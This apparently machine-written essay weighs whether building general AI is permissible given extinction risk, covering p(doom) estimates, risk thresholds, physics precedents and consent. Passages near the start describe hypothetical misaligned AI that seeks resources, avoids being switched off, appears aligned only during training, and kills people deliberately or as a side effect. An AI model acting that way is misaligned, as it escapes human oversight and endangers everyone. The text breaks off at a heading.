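# Whether anyone may build general AI if it could cause human extinction

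## What does the case against building any general AI claim?

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. Many people in the field, including the heads of some of these companies, think it could cause human extinction. Some philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners say no one may build it, at least while the danger lasts. Others think the benefits could outweigh the danger, or that careful developers would leave people safer than a ban would.

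The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but for years the debate stayed among specialists. It reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him.

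A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual field. General AI need not be superintelligent, but many researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence quickly, because a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work can also do AI research and help design its successors. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. The extinction risk of a course of action is the probability that it kills every human. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but machines make every important decision.

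### Why a misaligned system could kill everyone

The worry is that a general AI could take over the world and might try to. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) argues that machines could far exceed humans in the abilities needed for a takeover, because evolution probably hasn't reached the upper limit of intelligence and thinking doesn't seem to require a biological brain. Whether a system would try depends on its training. Developers don't write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They start with billions of random numbers and let an automated process adjust them until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the system will pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compare this process with evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As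 AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells it, natural selection favoured ancestors who looked for energy-rich food, and so gave people a taste for sweetness. People later gained enough power over their surroundings to invent sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Training for human approval could likewise leave a system with a drive that leads it to win approval during training but not afterwards.

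Such a system could kill everyone without hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could lead to extinction. The system could kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or people could die as a side effect of whatever it does with the planet. Humans treat orangutans in the second way, clearing their forests without any ill will. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton mentioned manipulation, engineered viruses and cyberattacks as possible means on BBC Newsnight in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill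 Humans*. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know the method. They compare the problem to watching the chess program Stockfish play a human, when no spectator can predict its moves but anyone can predict who wins. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because chess programs have beaten people in a great many games and nobody has watched a machine try to take over the world.

### The argument, premise by premise

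Put as premises, the case against building runs like this:

1. Building general AI carries a real chance of human extinction.
2. Extinction would defeat every interest that an organisation committed to human interests serves.
3. Such an organisation may not take that chance except to avert something worse.

So such an organisation may not build general AI.

The conclusion also requires the claim that building general AI would not avert something worse, because premise 3 includes the larger-catastrophe exception. Since little is worse than the death of everyone, "something worse" will usually mean a higher chance of the same outcome from another source, such as a war or an engineered plague.

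The argument covers only organisations committed to human interests, which fits the companies in question. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, that OpenAI grew out of a similar ideal and distrust of DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI later produced Anthropic. The argument holds such developers to their own stated purpose. Premise 2 would not cover a company that cared only about profit, though that hardly improves the company's position. Outright opposition is the view that nobody should build general AI, whatever the ordinary benefits. It therefore adds that if those who work for humanity may not run the risk on its behalf, those with narrower aims may not either.

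Premise 1 is a factual claim that people debate using evidence. Premise 2 is close to undeniable, because people must be alive to benefit from cures, wages and freedoms. The moral disagreement is nearly all about premise 3. Two people can agree that the chance of extinction is 10% and that extinction would be the loss of everything, but one may think a large enough benefit can justify the risk, while the other thinks only preventing something worse can.

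In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing that risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These three endorsed something like premise 1 and went on building AI. Unless they were insincere, they must reject premise 3 or believe that the exception covers them.

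Häggström's illustration shows why the premise is appealing. A taxi driver, annoyed by a rising drawbridge, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and the two relatives beside you. Hardly anyone would accept. But the example is easy because five minutes is such a small benefit. It doesn't settle whether to accept such a risk for a cure for cancer, or how small a risk must be before we can ignore it. Häggström concedes that crossing a street has a minute probability of setting off events that end in global catastrophe, and nobody stays at home for that reason. Without the word "real" in premise 1, premise 3 would forbid crossing the street.

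A deeper difficulty is that people risk their lives for things other than safety. A patient who accepts dangerous surgery to escape a fatal disease follows the rule in premise 3, but a mountaineer breaks it, and few would call that wrong. Defenders of the premise have to explain how the AI developer differs from the mountaineer. The obvious candidates are that the mountaineer risks mainly his own life, and that the rest of the world would survive his death.

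### Four conclusions that people run together

"Don't build it" can mean at least four things:

- Nobody should ever build general AI.
- Nobody should build it until someone has proved it safe.
- Private companies should not build it.
- Nobody should build it without public agreement.

The three premises support a conditional prohibition, a ban that lasts until someone proves safety, but not a permanent ban. If someone found a way to build general AI with no appreciable risk to human survival, premise 1 would become false and the argument would no longer hold. The case for a permanent ban has to add that the risk will never fall far enough, or raise a different kind of objection, such as the loss of human dignity.

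A ban on private companies also needs its own argument, because a misaligned system would be just as deadly if a government ministry had built it. That argument must rest on commercial pressure or on who has the right to make such decisions. The demand for public agreement would stand even if the system were perfectly safe. Häggström thinks that successfully building general AI would by itself upend the labour market and every other part of society, so going ahead without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice.

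The best-known calls for prohibition sit in different places on this map.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", as The Decoder quotes them, and anything like the present understanding of AI. This claim is narrower than their title, which reads like "never", because it doesn't cover a superintelligence built with different techniques and a better understanding. Scher and colleagues, who work in MIRI's technical governance team, draft a treaty that would go with this position. It would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide until people can develop it safely, which they think might take decades, and it would bind governments as well as companies.

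The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is a single sentence with more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and be able to control it, and strong public buy-in. A developer who satisfied only itself that its system was safe would meet neither condition. The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus or how strong the buy-in must be. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, says in a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, says in the same release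 that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody could ever meet the safety condition, and the prohibition would be permanent.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks for a worldwide pause on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It is the only one of these calls that touches on all four conclusions. PauseAI says nobody should ever train such systems if the alignment problem has no solution. Even if the problem is solved, it says, a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control, so handing the project from a company to its government would not satisfy PauseAI.

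These calls also differ in what they would stop. The Statement is about superintelligence, and someone could sign it and still welcome general AI. It therefore can't be cited as opposition to general AI without also arguing that general AI would soon turn into superintelligence. PauseAI would stop earlier, at systems more powerful than GPT-4, and one of its markers for such a system is more than 10^25 arithmetical operations in training. Scher and colleagues would halt progress earlier still, before anyone builds a general AI that could automate AI research. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of PauseAI's figure.

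### How probable people think the catastrophe is

Researchers often call their personal estimate of the probability of disaster from AI their "p(doom)". The table gives some of the best-known figures. Several come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and one comes from a list kept by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports AI Impacts' latest survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the figure for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

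| Who | When | Probability | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | close to 100% | general AI kills literally everyone | AI Impacts |
| Bengio | 2023 | about 20% | it "turns out catastrophic" | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Häggström; Scher and colleagues |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
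| Hinton | 2024 | over 50% | "the existential threat" | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans within a decade | International Business Times |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | human extinction within a decade | Axios |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | median 10%, mean 18.3% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Portfolio |
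| LeCun | listed in 2025 | under 0.01% | "doom", undefined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

The "of what" column matters as much as the percentages. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented one of the main methods for training chatbots, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period. Quoting only one of those numbers can make him sound calm or desperate. Other estimates use "catastrophe" to mean something far smaller. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. That would be terrible, but the chance of an outcome that size can't support the argument from extinction.

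These figures are not measurements, because no one has a record of past general AIs from which to count disasters. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton describes such estimates as wild guesses and gut feeling. His own have ranged from 10% to over 50%, perhaps partly because he was answering different questions.

The AI Impacts survey is the best available measure of opinion among researchers beyond the famous names, but it has weaknesses. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. They think the sample probably has too few people from the frontier companies. The median estimate of the risk rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round, in which 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. But researchers disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*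 (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%. Answers also depend on wording. Respondents in the latest round gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2098, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median of around 50% among people at a public debate at Harvard before anyone had spoken.

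Another problem is that the survey and premise 1 concern different probabilities. The survey asks how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, while the premise is about how likely that is *if someone builds general AI*. Respondents' answers already include the chance that nobody will build it, or not soon, so the probability relevant to the premise is probably higher. The philosopher Toby Ord gave both kinds of estimate in 2020, in slightly different terms. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%, and the chance that humanity fails to survive in charge of its future at 20% if something more intelligent than us appears this century.

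Yudkowsky and Soares dislike expressing the risk as a single probability, or p(doom). Someone may give a high number because they think disaster is unavoidable, or because they think people could avoid it but won't, and these views call for opposite responses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even 5% would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field.

The researchers' estimates still give premise 1 some support. The premise requires only a real chance of extinction, and it would be strange to deny that there is one when half of the researchers who answered put it at 10% or more. But the estimates can't show whether the chance is 2% or 20%, and anyone who thinks some risk of extinction is acceptable will need to know which it is.

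### Those who reject the first premise

Some experts think there is no chance that AI will cause human extinction, or too small a chance to plan around. LeCun says that any estimate is a guess but that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the more cautious objection that it is still unclear how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports other critics' complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and threats to workers' rights.

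These objections differ in strength. Premise 1 could be true even if the complaint about distraction is entirely fair. Lawfare's open questions count heavily against the claim that everyone *will* die, but much less against the claim that everyone might, since not knowing how hard alignment is gives no reason to think it easy. Only a view like LeCun's, that the probability is tiny, contradicts premise 1. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. But whoever has the burden of proof, the argument depends on premise 1, so someone who shares LeCun's estimate can accept premises 2 and 3 and still find no reason in them to stop.

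## How probable must extinction be before building is wrong?

The word "real" in premise 1 doesn't specify how large a chance of extinction must be before premise 3 forbids taking it. Häggström compares his taxi driver, who would take a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car to save five minutes, with Sam Altman deciding in 2025 whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He lists three differences. First, the passengers know the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Second, the stakes are much larger with GPT-5, which might do far more good than saving five minutes and might kill eight billion people rather than four. Third, the driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the people he may be endangering.

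Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver. The missing permission probably does, although it is hard to say what consent from eight billion people would look like. The larger stakes are a weaker reason than they seem, because the benefit grows with the number of people just as the loss does. Five minutes each is not worth a 1% chance of death, whether four people take the deal or eight billion do. If a model gave each person much more than five minutes' worth of good, the deal would be better than the driver's. The stakes alone support Häggström's conclusion only if the death of everyone is worse than eight billion separate deaths, or if one more product does little for each person.

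### Why the limit can't be zero

Suppose the driver proposes a milder manoeuvre, with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash (one in a million trillion trillion). Häggström wouldn't object, because he runs a far greater risk of death whenever he crosses a street. He guesses that each crossing also has a greater than 10^-30 chance of setting off a global disaster, as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 set off the First World War. Nobody could live by a limit of zero, so there must be an acceptable-risk threshold above 10^-30, which is the highest extinction risk at which building would still be permissible.

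A threshold could mark how small a risk must be before people can disregard it, as they disregard the risk in crossing a street, or how large a risk a particular gain would justify. Premise 3 allows only the first kind of threshold. Above it, only protection from something worse can justify the risk.

### Aaronson's 2%

The best-known figure comes from *Should GPT exist?* (2023), which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He writes that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

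Häggström retells this as a trade-off about safety, in which a 2% risk is worth taking because AI might save us from other threats to our survival. Aaronson raises those other threats in a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He says there that even before AI he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change or collapsing ecosystems. He then gives a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it plays a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favours going ahead with extreme caution. His 2% estimate of the danger in this post is separate from the 2% limit in the original post, which is the most danger he would accept.

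Anyone who would accept a 2% risk for the sake of knowledge rejects premise 3, because knowledge is not protection. Someone who would accept it only to escape a greater danger can agree with the premise, under the larger-catastrophe exception. But if AI is about as likely to end humanity as to save it, the exception does little to justify building it, and the decision to build needs another reason, such as Aaronson's curiosity.

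Häggström declines to say how probable extinction must be before building is wrong. He says only that the limit is far above 10^-30 and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He can still conclude that what the companies are doing is wrong, because his estimate of the risk exceeds any limit in that range. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 100,000 would need a more precise limit, because a limit of 2% would permit building and a limit of one in a million would forbid it.

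### Counting expected deaths

One way to look for the limit is to multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people alive. Häggström tries a risk of one in a million. With 8 billion people, that is 8,000 deaths on average, which he considers a great many for a single product. By the same calculation, Aaronson's 2% comes to 160 million.

Even taken at face value, the sum doesn't support premise 3. Anyone who condemns a release by counting expected deaths also has to count the lives it would save. If the model's medical discoveries were expected to save 20,000 lives, the same arithmetic would favour releasing it, but under premise 3, cures can't justify a chance of extinction.

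Häggström himself won't base a prohibition on this calculation, because philosophers dispute whether it is right to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worth taking, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

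Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain.
- A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing a swap that barely lowers the probability, however much larger the prize becomes.
- A *non-transitive* theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

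The same choice arises for losses. A theory that is reckless about losses would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of suffering for enough additional years. Multiplying probability by value leads to recklessness about gains if value has no upper limit, and about losses if it has no lower limit. A limit to how bad things can be would prevent recklessness about losses, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt there is one, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less because many came before it.

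Little of this applies to the 8,000 expected deaths, because the devil needs prizes that can grow without limit and the number of people now alive is fixed. At a risk of 10^-30, the calculation gives 8 × 10^-21 expected deaths, which fits the ordinary view that nobody need worry about such a risk. The problem arises when the calculation also includes everyone who might ever live. Häggström notes that on some of Bostrom's estimates, even a risk of 10^-30 then gives trillions of expected deaths, which would rule out even crossing a street. AI enthusiasts can face the same problem if they would risk everything living people have for a small chance of an unimaginably good future.

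A simpler reason to doubt multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of deaths is that it treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone as exactly as bad as killing 8,000 people for certain. The gamble may seem better because almost certainly nobody would die. It may also seem much worse, since nobody would be left to recover if it failed. The multiplication gives us no way to choose between these reactions.

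### Adding up over many releases

The person with the ticket lost everything by accepting a long series of small risks that each looked reasonable. Häggström warns that a series of AI releases could end the same way. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If every release carries a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^n. That chance is 82% after ten releases and first falls below half, to 49.3%, after 35.

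This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose the only danger is a 2% chance that the training method all the companies share produces systems that will turn on people once they can. Then either every release is dangerous or none is, and the total risk stays at 2% however many there are. The real risks are probably partly correlated. A limit of 2% per release therefore permits a total risk of anything from 2% to near certainty, depending on facts that nobody knows.

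The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Aaronson on Astral Codex Ten, argues that technology is usually an excellent bet and that people should take it when they stand to lose less than everything. He imagines a gambler who starts with $1,000 and guesses coin tosses correctly 75% of the time, doubling his stake when he is right and losing it when he is wrong. Staking everything each time gives the highest average total, about $7,600 after five tosses, but that average comes entirely from the case where he wins every toss. He has a 76% chance of being broke by then. He does better in the long run by staking half his money each time, which is known as Kelly betting. If humanity tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, some people would die in accidents and the rest would live in plenty. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, humanity would have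 a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

Alexander doesn't rule out ever staking everything. He says the first vaccination had some tiny chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he finds a world that never tries AI and dies of something else rather depressing. His analogy is also limited, because Kelly betting is advice for people who will bet again. If humanity gambles on general AI only once, repeated betting can't ruin it, and the question is again how much worse it is to lose everything than to lose a lot.

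If a limit per release doesn't work, the limit should cover every release by every developer until people have general AI that they know to be safe or have stopped trying to build it. It should also cover what happens inside the companies, because, as Häggström points out, staff have to run a model to test it, and a dangerous model could do harm then. This total is the transition risk, the one-off danger of bringing general AI into existence. If the limit were 2% and there were 35 releases with equal, independent risks, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700. No company could keep the total within the limit alone, because it can't control how much risk its rivals add.

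### The limits physicists have considered

In the 1940s some physicists developing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos wondered whether an explosion could start a nuclear chain reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. The reaction could spread only if the burning air produced energy faster than it lost it. A report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that the losses to radiation always exceed the gains. The three assumed the worst where the physics was uncertain, but they still recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

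Häggström finds it alarming that the first test went ahead in July 1945 with that doubt unresolved. The report is dated 1946, so its last sentence is imperfect evidence of what anyone believed at the time of the test. Häggström also compares that sentence to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also called for more research. OpenAI still released the model. The wording is similar, but the physicists were in a stronger position because they could argue from known laws of nature that the disaster wouldn't happen. AI developers have to rely largely on tests, which can miss things.

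The bomb project also produced a threshold, though a doubtful one. In 1959 the magazine *American Weekly* published the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Konopinski's report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. But Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck, though he could easily have done so and his reputation was at stake.

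In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about the puzzle through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". So the three-in-a-million figure is worthless as an estimate of the risk. It is better evidence of what one senior scientist would have tolerated to help win a world war, though it rests on a single interview more than a decade later. It is also hard to reconcile with another remark of Compton's, quoted by Inside Science, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that remark rules out accepting even a three-in-a-million risk.

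Kent's main subject is a later scare, from around 2000, when critics feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of exotic matter that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and used this to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group's main limit was 2 × 10^-8, or one in 50 million, over the collider's planned ten years. The group called this safe and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent points out their mistake, which was the per-release error. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, 50 million successive ten-year runs would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

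Kent then converted the limits on the risk into expected deaths. The world population was then six billion, so a limit of one in 50 million means up to 120 expected deaths, and the other group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, means up to 60,000. These are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. The other group thought that physical theory alone ruled the disaster out, but it had at first presented its limits as reassuring in themselves, and Kent understands that the US government approved the experiments partly on that basis. After he objected, the group withdrew the claim and said it was not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable.

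Kent compared the collider with existing policy on radiation hazards and concluded that, to be consistent with that policy, its risk would have to be no more than about 10^-15 a year, even for people who tolerate risk well and place no value on future generations. He doubts that everyone will ever agree on one number, but he wants people to settle on limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it. Otherwise the public may reasonably suspect that the scientists are defending a decision they have already made.

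*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes how the American judge Richard Posner proposed a federal board to review research in fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Someone would still have to decide what probability of extinction counts as "undue", but under his scheme it would not be the people who wanted to run the experiment.

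| Limit | Whose | For the sake of | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Aaronson | answers to humanity's greatest questions | 160 million |
| 3 in a million | Compton, according to Buck | an atomic bomb in wartime | 24,000 |
| 10^-15 a year | Kent | collider experiments | one every 125,000 years |

These limits are too far apart to reflect one shared standard. A better reason for taking the risk doesn't always come with a looser limit, since Compton had a world war to win and his limit is still more than 6,000 times stricter than Aaronson's. For many people, though, the choice of limit makes no practical difference. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, is above all three. The choice could matter for LeCun, whose estimate of under 0.01% is within Aaronson's limit but not necessarily within Compton's.

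### When the safety argument is itself mistaken

A limit is useful only if someone can find out whether a project meets it, which is difficult when the limit is very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. The calculation may use the wrong theory, leave something out of the model or contain an arithmetic mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is much greater than the calculated risk, that figure is suspect.

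Physicists' figures for collider disasters show how far a calculated probability can fall below the risk that remains once we allow for mistakes in the argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10^-40. Suppose that one careful safety argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that in those cases the chance of disaster is one in a million. Mistaken arguments then contribute a risk of 10^-9, which is 10^31 times Mangano's figure, so his figure adds almost nothing to the total. More generally, if *q* is the chance that a safety argument is unsound and *r* is the chance of disaster when it is, the risk is at least *q* × *r*, however small the calculated probability.

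With colliders, *r* may be tiny, because a mistake in the proof that strangelets are harmless is no reason to think that strangelets exist. Theory and the survival of the Moon also provided separate arguments for safety, and both would have to be wrong for a disaster to happen. With general AI, by contrast, there are positive reasons to expect a misaligned system to seek power, and there is no natural record of such systems running safely for billions of years. If a developer's safety argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the chance of extinction is 10% when it is, the risk is at least one in a thousand. That is within Aaronson's limit but more than 300 times Compton's.

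The same reasoning also applies to confident pessimists. Someone whose argument makes extinction 99% likely should allow for a mistake in it, which will usually lower the figure. But it takes a lot of doubt to lower it to an acceptable level. If the argument has a 50% chance of being wrong, and there is no danger if it is wrong, the risk is still about 50%. To get below Aaronson's 2%, one would have to be about 98% sure that the argument is wrong.

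## May a developer impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it?

If a developer could show that its system's extinction risk was below Aaronson's 2%, Aaronson might accept that risk for himself in exchange for the answers he wants. But the system would put eight billion other people in the same danger, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. On a rights-based view, imposing the risk wrongs them, even if each can expect a large benefit.

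Medicine already follows such a rule. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation would help. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström quotes Bostrom's comparison of developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The complaint is fair, because a surgeon would need the patient's consent even for that operation.

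The demand for consent is separate from premise 3. If all eight billion people freely accepted a 10% risk in return for much longer lives, the developer would meet the demand for consent but still violate premise 3. A developer whose system would avert something worse could satisfy premise 3 without asking anyone.

### A right not to be put at risk

Robert Nozick gives the classic treatment in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He describes a person's rights as a boundary and asks why others may not cross it without permission if they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his answers is that people would live in fear. If anyone could break your arm as long as he paid for it, you would dread it, and nobody would compensate you for the dread if your arm was never broken. Another is that full compensation only puts the victim back where he started, so the person who crossed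 the boundary keeps all the profit. If that person had needed permission, the victim could have bargained for a share. AI developers who needed permission would likewise have to offer people something definite.

Nozick admits that natural rights theories like his have trouble with risk. Breaking someone's arm plainly violates their rights, but many acts only might result in such a violation, and he can't see a principled way for these theories to say which probabilities are too high.

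In Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990), a man comes home and switches on his hall light, as he does every evening. Through coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks the man has infringed his neighbour's right not to be harmed, although nobody could blame him. By the same reasoning, a developer whose system killed everyone would have infringed everyone's rights, however careful the developer had been. It is a separate question whether a developer also wrongs people by exposing them to the risk if they all survive.

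A good reason to say no is that imposing a risk on people without their agreement can wrong them even if it never harms them. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the chamber is empty. She never learns of it, but most people would say that he wronged her.

### Why people may drive

The main objection to a right not to be put at risk is that people put strangers at risk all the time, which is also why the acceptable-risk threshold can't be zero. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the examples of a driver whose brakes might fail and a householder whose appliances might start a fire. Defenders of the right have to explain why it forbids Russian roulette but allows driving to work.

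The obvious difference between general AI and aviation is the size of the risk. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, and whose lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts is one in a million. A 10% risk of extinction gives each person a chance of death 100,000 times as large. Nozick's difficulty about where to draw the line matters little here, because such a risk is far above any limit people would set. But if the extinction risk were one in a million, each person would bear no more risk than Jeb does, and individual risk alone would not distinguish general AI from aviation. Anyone who thinks the death of everybody calls for a stricter limit needs a reason other than the size of each person's risk.

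Reciprocity might justify imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Drivers endanger each other for much the same benefit, so each can accept the risk he bears in return for the risk he imposes. But the few people building general AI endanger the rest of humanity, who impose nothing comparable on them. The developers would die too, but sharing a danger with people doesn't make them willing to face it, just as passengers aren't made willing by a captain who sails into a storm with them. Still, reciprocity doesn't seem necessary. Most people think airline passengers may put Jeb at risk by flying over him, though he imposes no risk on them.

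Flying over Jeb may be acceptable because of compensation. Rahul Kumar, a philosopher whom Endörfer discusses, thinks a principle permitting air travel can answer Jeb's objection if it requires due care and gives anyone the debris injures a claim to compensation. Yunmeng Cai similarly requires a guarantee that compensation will reasonably reduce the victims' harm. Families can be compensated after an ordinary fatal accident, though the dead can't. A developer of general AI can't guarantee compensation for extinction, because no families would be left to receive it and no company, insurer or court would be left to provide it.

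The developer could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose a person would want $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. At that rate, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, which is more than six times the world's annual output. People in poor countries might accept less, but that is an uncomfortable reason to lower the estimate. Endörfer also finds it somewhat callous to pay only for the risk. If losing an arm warrants $1 million in compensation, a payment in proportion to Jeb's one-in-a-million risk would be one dollar, which would be no help to him if the debris hit him.

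The developer's best reply is that the people put at risk would share in the benefit. Jeb gets nothing from aviation, whereas general AI might cure diseases that anyone could catch. That makes the gamble less like using people for someone else's profit. But the benefit isn't guaranteed, because it depends on who owns the system and what they do with it. A share in the benefit also doesn't replace consent, since a patient may refuse surgery that would help them.

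A ban would also restrict developers, which raises the question of whether the public would owe them compensation. Nozick thinks that people who forbid someone an ordinary and important activity because he is unusually dangerous at it should compensate him for the disadvantage, as when they forbid an epileptic to drive. He intends this principle to exclude people who want to play Russian roulette on others or who have a special and dangerous manufacturing process. Building general AI looks much more like using such a process than like driving, so the principle probably would not entitle developers to compensation.

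### Could anyone reasonably reject the gamble?

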